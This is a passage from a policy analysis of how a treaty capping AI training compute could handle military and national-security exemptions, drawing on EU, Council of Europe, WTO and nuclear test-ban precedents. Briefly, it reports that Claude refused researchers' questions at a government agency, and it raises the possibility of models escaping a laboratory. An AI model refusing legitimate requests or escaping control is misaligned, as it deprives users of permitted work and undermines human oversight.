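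The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, belongs to the same department. It nevertheless obtained Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) relayed the first reports in April. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency had lost access to a newer version. In August the NSA was still testing Mythos to look for flaws in American military networks and ways into Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A former senior official told the New York Times that stopping completely would resemble "unilateral disarmament".

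It is unclear whether those tests continued after the October halt. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for "war activities" or for tasks that Anthropic refuses to support. His answer, reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), does not rule out continued testing of Mythos.

If a treaty held companies to the training cap, the armed forces would also stop getting stronger models from them. Exempting only government computers would not fix this unless government laboratories could replace the companies' engineers as well as their chips. Defence ministries would therefore have reason to demand an exemption that covered their contractors.

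The dispute also gives ministries a reason to train models themselves. The appeals court found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block military work (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). It also considered evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Training a model inside a government laboratory would remove the outside vendor, but the model might still refuse requests or behave in unexpected ways.

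### A company's cluster, a laboratory's land and a later release

Suppose a company trains one very large model on its own chips, then adapts one copy for the public and another for a defence ministry. This is plausible, since Anthropic already offers a government version of its model, ClaudeGov. Nearly all the computation would go into the shared model, so nobody could neatly divide it into civilian and military parts. An exemption based on the defence contract would free the whole run from the cap, while one based on government ownership of the chips would free none of it.

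A stricter rule could apply the full cap to the shared model and exempt only later training on machines dedicated to the government. The ministry could then add secret data without giving the company a way around the cap. But the ministry would have to build on a shared model no larger than everyone else's, and many ministries would consider that too little.

Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as later training. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA and customised Mythos for particular tasks. Customising could mean changing the model's parameters, which uses training compute, or only writing instructions and software around it, which doesn't. An outside inspector could not tell which had happened without seeing the work.

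Privately owned computers on government land raise a different problem, because the government may own little besides the land. Argonne expects private investors to put at least $6 billion into the first 18 months of its proposed centre, and it has asked companies about reserving capacity there. A clause that exempted "national laboratories" by location would cover companies that reserved capacity, even if their work had nothing to do with defence.

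Lux shows how large that loophole could be. The machine offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is one server with eight chips. At 40% utilisation, that is about 10^26 FLOP, of which AMD's half is about 5 × 10^25. TechRadar describes that half as up for sale. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a commercial customer that bought all of it could train a model using fifty times the compute the law allowed in a private data centre.

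Exempting only the hours of government use, instead of whole buildings, would close much of this gap. The laboratory would log who used which nodes and when. But inspectors would have to either trust the log or check it against the jobs the machine ran, and checking it would bring back the problem of secrecy.

A model developed through government work could also be sold commercially. The Energy Department wants to use Solstice and Equinox to train frontier models for open science, which suggests that it hopes to share at least some results. Companies and universities in Genesis projects typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government receives a right to use them. It is unclear how that arrangement applies to a trained model's parameters. If a company could keep the parameters, a few months of government work would let it sell a model that its competitors could not legally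 train.

### A declared allowance

One way to contain an exemption is to limit the total computing it allows. The earlier example allowed 10^26 FLOP a year for government training above the ceiling. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory could spend that allowance on 50 models at twice the ceiling or on one model at a hundred times the ceiling. The single large model would probably be much more dangerous, so the exemption also needs a limit on the computing used to train each model.

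The rules would also have to prevent governments from carrying unused computation forward, because five years of unused allowance would let a government train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory could also put more than one year's allowance into a model by pausing its training halfway through in December and resuming in January. The count for each model would therefore have to include all the computation used to train it, in any year, and to train any earlier model from which it started.

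Whether other states could check the total depends on the machine. Lux would have to run nearly all year to reach 10^26 FLOP. Solstice could reach it in a month or less, so other governments would want evidence that it was used for something else for the rest of the year.

A cluster's size is easier to check than its use, so negotiators could set the allowance in chips and let each government keep one exempt cluster of, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and 8-bit arithmetic might double that. Inspectors could count the chips, check that no cable linked them to another cluster, and measure the electricity supply without reading any military data.

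A government could still cheat by building a second cluster in secret or by swapping the declared cluster's chips for faster ones between visits. It could also train one model for several years, which other states could detect only with access to the work itself. But they would know roughly the most that the declared cluster could do, even if they distrusted every statement about how the government used it.

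Disclosure would harm some agencies more than others. The Energy Department has already published chip counts for Solstice and Equinox, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers* gives Solstice's power demand as 200 megawatts. Declaring such a machine would tell a rival little new. An intelligence agency that rents space in a classified cloud would reveal much more, including that it was training a large model.

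The allowance would have to shrink as algorithms improved, and even a modest allowance could be too high for the treaty's purpose. An exempt model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use about 25 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1. If negotiators set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because they feared that larger models might escape control, this allowance would still permit such models, though fewer of them.

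### Keeping exempt models out of civilian use

Under a ban on transfer, a government could train models above the cap, but nobody could use them outside defence. The main benefit is that companies would have less reason to seek military contracts as a way around the cap, because they could never sell the resulting models commercially.

Governments can quickly restrict a model that is kept only on its developer's computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, then restored them when the department lifted the order at the end of the month. A government that published an exempt model's parameters for scientists to download could not undo the release in the same way.

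The most obvious way to transfer an exempt model's capabilities is to copy its parameters. A developer can also train a smaller model on the exempt model's answers, or use the exempt model to write training data and better software. Engineers who worked on the exempt model would remember which methods succeeded. A serious ban on transfer would have to cover these routes, perhaps by keeping contractors' staff off similar civilian projects for a few years. Companies with few top engineers would object strongly.

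The word "civilian" is also hard to define. Lux's government projects include designing fusion power plants and forecasting river flow in the Tennessee Valley. If the ban covered all civilian use, national laboratories could not use exempt models for much of the work that justifies their computers, but if it covered only commercial use, a laboratory could use an exempt model to help a power company and classify the work as research.

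An inspector might catch a crude violation by comparing a commercial model's ability with its declared training. A model that seemed too strong for that training would justify questions, but better algorithms could also explain its strength. The ban would therefore depend heavily on records, whistleblowers and penalties, and it would do nothing about accidents inside the military laboratory.

### Limiting the exemption to narrow models

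A treaty could instead exempt only models built for one military task, such as recognising submarines from sound recordings or predicting when an aircraft engine will fail. Such a model may be dangerous in war, but it is much less likely than a general-purpose model to make plans of its own or to help design its successor. For a treaty concerned with loss of control, this would be the least harmful exemption of the three.

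An exemption limited to narrow models would also offer ministries the least. Many of these models need too little computation to reach even a strict ceiling, so they would rarely need the exemption. The Pentagon valued Claude for its range. Analysts used it to help identify possible targets in satellite images and drone footage, and officials used Maven to prepare one-page reports for their commanders.

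Defining a narrow model by its purpose would be easy to abuse, because the NSA could describe Mythos as a tool for testing networks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. Models of similar ability can evidently serve both a specialised agency and ordinary customers, so a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to what else it can do.

A better definition would be based on the model itself. Inspectors could limit the kinds of data used to train it, or require the host to show that it fails a set of tasks unrelated to its purpose. A submarine detector that could also write computer code would not qualify. The host's staff could run the tests while inspectors watched, so the inspectors would not need a copy of the model. They would still need some assurance that the tested model was the one the military used, and that nobody had trained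 it to fail the tests.

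## National-security exclusions in existing AI law

The first international treaty on AI and the European Union's AI Act both contain military exclusions that negotiators of a training cap could use as a starting point. A defence ministry could cite either as normal practice. But both laws are about how people use AI and whose rights it affects, and neither limits how large a model anyone may train.

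### Security and defence in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention would require countries that join it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3 excludes much of the work of armies and their contractors, which the duties would otherwise cover.

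Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exclusion comes with the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." An agency that wanted to avoid questions would therefore prefer to call its work defence. Some agencies could do so easily, such as the NSA, which is part of the US Department of Defense.

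According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the drafters meant the security clause to cover companies as well as agencies, but only as far as an activity relates to national security. If a system has both security and civilian purposes (dual use), the convention still covers the civilian ones. It also covers ordinary police work. The drafters took the defence clause from the organisation's founding statute, which puts defence outside the Council's remit. Governments negotiating a training cap would not be bound by such a statute, so the clause is a weaker precedent than its wording suggests.

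Article 3(3) may matter more for a cap, although it doesn't mention security. It excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training mostly happens at that stage, so the convention largely doesn't regulate the activity that a cap would limit, whether a company or an army carries it out. The drafters expected a system to comply once it became available, including in its design and development, but its training would be over by then.

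The security clause lacks the words "it considers", so as written it is not a self-judging exception. Another member could argue that an activity had nothing to do with security. But the convention provides only for the two governments to resolve the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, and no court or inspectorate has the power to decide it. In practice, the government that relies on the clause will usually decide whether it applies.

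### What negotiators and critics wanted

It is hard to establish which governments asked for these exclusions. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the drafting group met in private and that states' negotiating positions remain closed to the public. The committee's secretariat refused her request for the records. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, write that the European Commission, the EU's executive, lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed only for security and defence. This would have matched the AI Act, which the EU was finishing at the same time.

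The compromises also came late, which limited scrutiny. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, attended the full committee's meetings but had no access to the drafting group. She reports in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the drafting group settled some of the final terms on scope at the very last stages, leaving the full committee no time for meaningful debate.

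Her report proposed deleting the defence clause and covering defence in a stricter version of the security clause. A state could then have restricted the convention only where AI activities were "necessary" to protect security or defence, and in line with international law. The Assembly (PACE) backed restrictions of this kind, according to its website, but governments kept the broader text. The proposal shows that drafters had an option between a full exclusion and none, since armies would have had to justify each departure from the rules.

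Civil-society groups objected for similar reasons. A statement published by ECNL, a non-profit legal centre, opposed any blanket exemption for national-security AI, and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 wanted negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for defence too. SecurityWeek warned that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as a security matter. Babická and Giacomin add that the European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether a security restriction on rights is necessary and proportionate, whereas a blanket exclusion applies without that test. They also point out that people often find civilian uses for military technology later, sometimes unexpectedly.

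The defence of the exclusions is that they made the Council of Europe's AI treaty easier to join. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks and that many EU governments preferred wide membership to strict terms. He expects the exemptions for security and for most private companies to weaken the treaty's effect, but thinks the compromises opened it to more countries. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes the same trade-off in human rights treaties generally, where more rigid terms tend to mean fewer ratifications.

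### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

So far the exclusions have helped win signatures but very few binding commitments. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
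| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisation | European Union |

The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so. The convention takes effect a little over three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's 46 member states. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states, whether or not they have already signed. The convention therefore can't enter into force before 2027.

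China did not take part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation once the convention was in force, with the consent of every member. The convention is therefore not evidence of what exemption would satisfy China. The US signature shows that the United States would sign an AI treaty that excluded defence, but not whether it would have refused one that covered defence.

### Military systems in civilian hands under the AI Act

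The AI Act, which is binding across the EU, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). An EU text reproduced by EU Monitor says the security exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity involved, so it covers contractors as well as ministries. The same text cites the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state. As with the Council of Europe, the exclusion exists partly because the lawmaker had limited power over the subject.

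The scope of the EU AI Act's national-security exclusion depends mostly on the word "exclusively". Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes how the law applies when a system moves between military and civilian use.

| Situation | Effect of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer builds a system for defence, and only armed forces use it | The Act does not apply |
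| Civilian body later uses a military system, even temporarily | The Act applies, and the civilian body must make sure the system complies |
| Company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes | The company must comply, but military use stays outside the Act |
| Army adopts a civilian system | The army's military use is outside the Act |

Suppose an army uses software to find vehicles in drone footage and lends it to a rescue service, which uses it to look for flood victims. The rescue service would have to check that the software met any requirements the Act set for that use. The army could keep using its own copy as before.

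This rule would partly solve the problem of a company that trains one large model and adapts copies for the public and for a ministry. If a cap exempted only training done exclusively for defence, the shared run would have to stay under the cap. But a company could train a model under a purely military contract and look for civilian customers a year later. The AI Act still works in that case, because the company can test the system, document it and correct faults before selling it. The computation that went into an oversized model can't be undone, so a cap would need to ban the transfer to civilian use or count the whole run against the company from the start.

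The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act refers to AI systems, while the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to general-purpose models. The duties attached to that threshold depend on a developer placing the model on the EU market. A ministry that trained a model above the threshold for its own secret use would probably have none of these duties, even without a military exclusion. The Act is therefore a poor guide to a treaty that would forbid the training itself.

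### The United Nations and the military summits

The United Nations has similarly separated civilian and military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which assesses research for governments, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet to discuss policy. It limited both to the non-military domain, and neither makes binding rules. The panel could presumably study the dangers of a commercial model that an army also uses, but a model trained inside a weapons laboratory would be much harder to fit into its mandate. Governments that discussed a training cap in the Dialogue would need a different forum, or a wider mandate, to apply it to armed forces.

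Military AI has its own series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The latest took place in Spain in February 2026, and Asia Financial reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration. The signatories included South Korea, Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed an earlier, less concrete "blueprint for action".

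The non-binding declaration contained 20 principles. Signatories affirmed that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and operator training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The principles reported from the summit concern safe use and do not limit the size of the models that armies may train.

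Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitate over joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries. A training cap that bound every army equally might ease that fear if inspectors could verify it, but an exemption would leave the fear in place.

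### Who decides whether security is at stake

Trade law has the best-known self-judging exception, and governments have tested it in disputes. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits the restrictions that countries may put on each other's goods. Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, to trade in arms and other supplies for the military, or to a war or "other emergency in international relations".

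For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review such a decision. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel gave the first ruling in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian freight traveling through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States also argued that the exception could not be reviewed.

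The panel rejected that argument but left governments much freedom. It read "it considers" as applying to the necessity of the action and not to the listed circumstances, so it decided for itself whether an emergency existed. Russia could define its own essential security interests and judge whether its restrictions were necessary, but it had to define those interests in good faith, and the restrictions had to have some plausible connection with them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency.

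Later cases showed that a government invoking a security exception can lose. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' use of Article XXI to defend its tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency of the kind the article requires. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and appealed to an appeals body that had no members. The panels were able to review the use of the exception, but their rulings did not make the United States change its policy.

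A cap could follow Article XXI in listing the circumstances in which a state may use the exemption. If the treaty let a state exceed the ceiling only during a war, or after inspectors had confirmed another state's violation, outsiders could check whether the condition had been met. The choice of circumstances would matter a great deal, because Article XXI's category for military supplies does not require an emergency, and a similar category in a cap could excuse most government compute in peacetime.

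Litigation would also be slow. Ukraine's WTO case over Russia's transit restrictions took about two and a half years, while the US Department of Energy's planned Solstice supercomputer could probably reach 10^27 FLOP in under five months. Traders notice border restrictions, and a government that loses a case can lift them. But other states might not learn of a secret training run until the model was finished, and a ruling could not remove what the engineers had learned. A self-judging exception in a cap would therefore need advance notice and a delay before training began, so that other states could object in time.

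### Limits on use and limits on creation

The case for copying these exclusions into a cap is weaker still because no other treaty limits how much computation is used to train a model. The drafters of the Council of Europe's convention stressed that other international law still covers security and defence. An army that uses AI to pick targets remains bound by the laws of war, and an intelligence agency remains bound by human rights treaties. But exempting an army from a cap would remove the only limit on the computation it uses for training.

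A training cap meant to prevent loss of control also has to apply earlier than a rights treaty. A rights treaty can reasonably apply only once someone uses a system, because an unused surveillance model harms few people. But a model could escape from the laboratory during testing, before the AI Act's rule about civilian use would take effect. That rule would suit a cap aimed only at commercial products much better.

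Other states also have more at stake in a training cap than in a rights convention. If France excludes its intelligence agencies from a rights convention, the people most directly affected are those the agencies watch. An American exemption from a training cap would also affect China, which might then stop observing the cap.

The existing laws are still useful evidence of the exemptions governments will ask for under a cap. Chinese statutes also reserve military matters for separate rules, so the practice is not exclusively Western. Governments insisted on keeping defence out of a convention that has no foreign inspectors and leaves its members wide discretion. A cap would require their armed forces to give up much more, and officials who proposed the same exclusion would probably regard it as routine.

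## The nuclear test ban and the weapons laboratories' supercomputers

Both AI laws exempt defence, but the nuclear powers have negotiated a ban that covers their own weapons programmes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. It resembles a training cap because it restricts a step in developing a weapon, whereas many arms-control treaties limit the weapon itself. To win support at home, the US government promised its weapons laboratories money, faster computers and freedom to continue experiments that stop short of an explosion. The treaty has never taken effect, so it is stronger evidence that governments will sign such a ban than that they will ratify it.

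### The thresholds the nuclear powers wanted

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests above ground, underwater and in space, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). Talks on banning underground tests as well began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where any member can block a decision. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes the talks in detail, drawing on Johnson's time reporting on them from Geneva for a group of British campaign organisations.

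The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all called the test ban "comprehensive", but they met privately to discuss which activities it should still allow. Most wanted to keep hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists set off a modified nuclear device that releases very little nuclear energy, though they could not agree on how much energy the experiments could release.

| Country | Yield it reportedly wanted to permit, in TNT equivalent |
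|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | up to 10 tonnes |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| China | no stated figure, perhaps 500 tonnes |

These figures are approximate and come from reports of the private talks. Even the lowest French figure was more than 50,000 times the American one, though all were much smaller than the Hiroshima bomb's yield of about 15,000 tonnes.

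The countries' positions differed partly because their laboratories had different capabilities. American designers considered a warhead safe if an accident, such as a bullet strike, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a yield above the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of TNT, so the government treated that amount as a margin of error around zero. France had not yet perfected its computer simulations and wanted data from larger explosions. China feared that it lacked the technology for very small tests, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. China therefore proposed banning any weapon test that released nuclear energy at all, which would have prevented its rivals from gaining an advantage through such tests.

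Britain and France also proposed an exemption for safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one test every five or ten years, which was close to a declared allowance. The other three nuclear powers opposed the exemption, apparently because nobody could verify that a safety test was not also improving a weapon. All the states without nuclear weapons opposed it too, and India and Pakistan argued in effect that governments should get rid of any weapon whose safety was in doubt. Britain and France dropped the proposal in April 1995.

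In August 1994, the United States proposed letting any country leave the treaty at a conference ten years after it took effect, without having to claim that its supreme interests were in danger. American allies objected most loudly, and critics called the clause discriminatory because it would mainly serve countries with test sites. The United States dropped the proposal in January 1995.

### Why the United States chose zero

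As late as July 1994, many negotiators would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments to get a test ban treaty quickly. They became less willing to do so in May 1995, after members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made that treaty permanent and so gave up much of their leverage over the nuclear powers. China tested a bomb within days, and France announced in June that it would resume testing in the Pacific.

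The Pentagon wanted to permit explosions of up to 500 tonnes, but the Energy Department and the US arms-control agency opposed this. Two physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that tests of 100 to 200 tonnes would help designers develop new weapons. On 4 August the JASON group, scientists who advise the US government, reported that explosions below 1,000 tonnes would add little to the safety of existing weapons. The same day, however, the Senate voted 56 to 44 to fund small tests, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a conservative critique of the ban.

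Public anger at the French tests added to the pressure. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French goods, and American campaigners sent the government more than 35,000 letters and messages. On 10 August France told the Geneva conference that it would accept a complete ban. The next day, Clinton (1995) announced in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* that the United States was adopting "zero yield" as its position.

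Clinton admitted that existing monitoring would not detect very small tests with high confidence. A zero-yield limit simplified the response to any explosion that inspectors found, because they would not have to argue about its size, but it did not make small tests easier to detect. It also ended the dispute over which threshold each country's laboratories deserved. Britain accepted zero in September 1995, China in March 1996 and Russia, after months of resentment, in May.

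The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion or contain the word "zero". The zero-yield rule depends on what governments said the ban meant, which later allowed them to accuse each other of applying a looser standard.

A training cap has no natural equivalent of zero yield. Experts have to choose any ceiling, such as 10^24 FLOP, and a defence ministry can always ask for a slightly higher one. If the nuclear talks are a guide, these requests would differ enormously, because each ministry would ask for as much as its own laboratories could use.

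### China's case for peaceful explosions

China also wanted to allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as reaching minerals. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country with little energy and mineral wealth per person could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. The United States and the Soviet Union had already abandoned similar programmes after finding few economic benefits and considerable environmental concerns.

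The main objection to allowing peaceful nuclear explosions was that an explosive for digging is essentially the same device as a bomb. China offered strict international supervision and proposed that only the nuclear powers carry out such explosions. India, which had described its own 1974 test as peaceful, then proposed adding countries that had already conducted one. Iran suggested letting four-fifths of the members approve individual requests. Campaigners warned that even an unused exemption could justify nuclear weapons research, because laboratories would set up teams to design a device without military value.

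In June 1996, a compromise that Canada worked out with China settled the dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty bans them, but under Article VIII any member can ask a review conference to consider allowing them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, so any other member could block the request, and the members would then have to amend the treaty in a way that ruled out military benefits. This let China tell critics at home that it had not given up the option permanently.

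Negotiators of a training cap could offer a similar clause to a government that wanted larger models for a purpose such as medical research. The clause would be of little use to a military, which would have to persuade its rivals in public before it could train anything.

### What the laboratories received

The American laboratories that design nuclear weapons lost the right to test them. In return, Clinton promised long-term support for stockpile stewardship, a programme to keep existing weapons safe and reliable without nuclear explosions. Scientists take ageing warheads apart, study how their materials change, and use computers to predict whether the weapons would still work. They check these predictions against laboratory experiments and records of past tests.

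Clinton had ordered the programme almost two years earlier, and Johnson writes that the government set it up to persuade the laboratories to move away from testing. Some of the laboratories' scientists wanted to continue nuclear tests, while others had a stake in the well-funded projects that would replace them. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised to keep a strong base of scientists, engineers and facilities (*Statement from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement*, 1995).

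Green Left's *India blamed, but US continues nuclear proliferation*, an article in a partisan Australian weekly, cites an estimate that the funding was about $3 billion a year, and by 1999 it was about $4.5 billion. Part of it paid for the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which bought supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions in three dimensions. Its first large machine, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, passed one trillion operations per second in late 1996. ASCI White, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a top speed of about 12 trillion in 2000. El Capitan, which Livermore uses for the same purpose today, reached 1.7 quintillion in a ranking test in 2024. All these speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic.

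The laboratories could also carry out subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The Energy Department announced the experiments in late 1995, a few months after Clinton's decision. The awkward timing led some people in Washington to suspect that the treaty's opponents in the laboratories were trying to sabotage it. The first experiment took place in Nevada in July 1997.

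Clinton attached six conditions, which he called safeguards, to American membership of the test ban treaty. The first was stockpile stewardship. The next four committed the government to maintain modern nuclear laboratories, keep a basic ability to resume testing, improve its monitoring of other countries' tests, and gather better intelligence on their nuclear programmes. Under the sixth, Clinton would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the defence and energy secretaries, advised by the laboratory directors and others, could no longer certify a weapon type that they considered critical.

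This last condition gave the laboratories influence over the treaty's future, because their directors would advise on certification every year. It was still narrower than an exemption, since a president who acted on their warning would have to consult Congress and withdraw openly, and until then the laboratories could not set off even the smallest nuclear explosion.

Other nuclear powers wanted similar assurances. In May 1996 Russia listed six conditions that closely resembled Clinton's, including support for its research laboratories and a right to withdraw if it lost confidence in a key weapon. An October 1995 draft in the Clinton Library (1995) proposed that American and Russian scientists cooperate on weapon safety and basic physics, partly to sustain the skills of the people responsible. This would begin only after the treaty was open and signed. The draft shows that American officials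 were considering how to reward a rival's laboratories as well as their own, though it does not prove that the offer persuaded Moscow.

### India's objection

India saw the laboratories' compensation as a loophole. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 20 June 1996 that the text was only a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty", according to the conference's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She argued that countries with nuclear weapons could keep improving them in laboratories, and that some had just carried out tests to collect data for their simulations. Countries without such data would have no comparable way to improve.

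By 1996 India had conducted one nuclear test, while the United States had conducted more than a thousand, over half of the world total given by the Arms Control Association (2025). Ghose had already warned in February that an indefinite freeze would extend the "net of discrimination" created by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Plenary Meeting*, 1996). In August India added that subcritical tests, advanced simulation and lasers could lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons (United Nations, 1996).

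Other countries shared India's objection. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) reports that Indonesia had formally proposed banning simulations and other non-explosive tests, and that Iran complained that a treaty permitting them was not comprehensive. The critics had a good example in France, which conducted its last tests partly so that its laboratories could maintain the arsenal afterwards without testing.

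John Holum, head of the US arms-control agency, replied that the treaty would stop the nuclear powers from pursuing new or advanced types of weapon and would support the trend towards smaller arsenals. Clinton similarly argued that the purpose of stewardship was to keep old weapons reliable. These replies were somewhat persuasive, since a military would probably hesitate to depend on a radically new design that nobody had tested. But they did not refute the narrower claim that experienced laboratories could modify old designs with much more confidence than newcomers could.

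A ban on simulation would also have been hard to verify. The treaty's monitoring network detects shock waves and radioactive material, and a computer simulation produces neither, so inspectors would have needed access to classified computers inside weapons laboratories. Western diplomats also found faults in a text that India had proposed in 1995, which would have allowed peaceful explosions and banned a kind of fusion experiment that India itself wanted to develop. India offered to revise the text and invited suggestions, but received none from Western delegations.

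India's motives were mixed. Ghose said openly that her country could not accept limits on its nuclear capability while its neighbours continued their weapons programmes. Johnson thinks India was deliberately creating grounds to reject the treaty, and American newspapers had reported preparations at an Indian test site in late 1995. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Even if India wanted to keep its own option to test, it could still have been right about the advantage that others would retain.

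A training cap would create a similar advantage. Countries that had trained the largest models before the cap took effect would keep those models, their engineers' experience and the records of failed attempts. If their laboratories could also continue related research that the cap did not cover, these countries might improve their systems while newcomers remained below the cap.

### Wide support without the essential states

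India blocked agreement on the test ban treaty in Geneva in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and India is one of them. Mexico had warned that such a rule would let a single country delay the treaty for reasons unrelated to testing. Negotiators of an AI training cap would face the same choice. If the cap could not take effect until every important country had ratified it, any one of them could block it, but if it took effect without some of them, the largest developers might not be bound by it.

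China signed the treaty in September 1996 but has never ratified it. The United States was the first to sign, but the Senate rejected ratification on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, far below the two-thirds majority needed. Only four Republicans voted for it.

Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms-control treaties, opposed the test ban because he doubted that monitoring and enforcement would stop other countries from testing, and he worried about keeping American weapons safe and reliable without tests. Other opponents pointed out that the stewardship programme would not be proven for years, since its most advanced computers and experimental facilities were unfinished. Some supporters answered that the treaty would preserve the American lead in test data. India had objected to the treaty on similar grounds. Party politics and a short debate also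 contributed to the treaty's defeat, and 62 senators had signed a letter asking to delay the vote.

Compensation helped to win over the administration and the laboratory directors, but not the Senate. Clinton had asked senators to give up testing permanently in exchange for a substitute that might not work. Even so, the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, and the stewardship programme has probably made it easier to go without testing.

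Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position, but it remains a signatory. The withdrawal raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The other eight countries are China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed the treaty, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not.

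The zero-yield rule has since come under more strain. On 30 October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, according to the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In September 2026, the Peace and Health Blog still described the American moratorium as intact.

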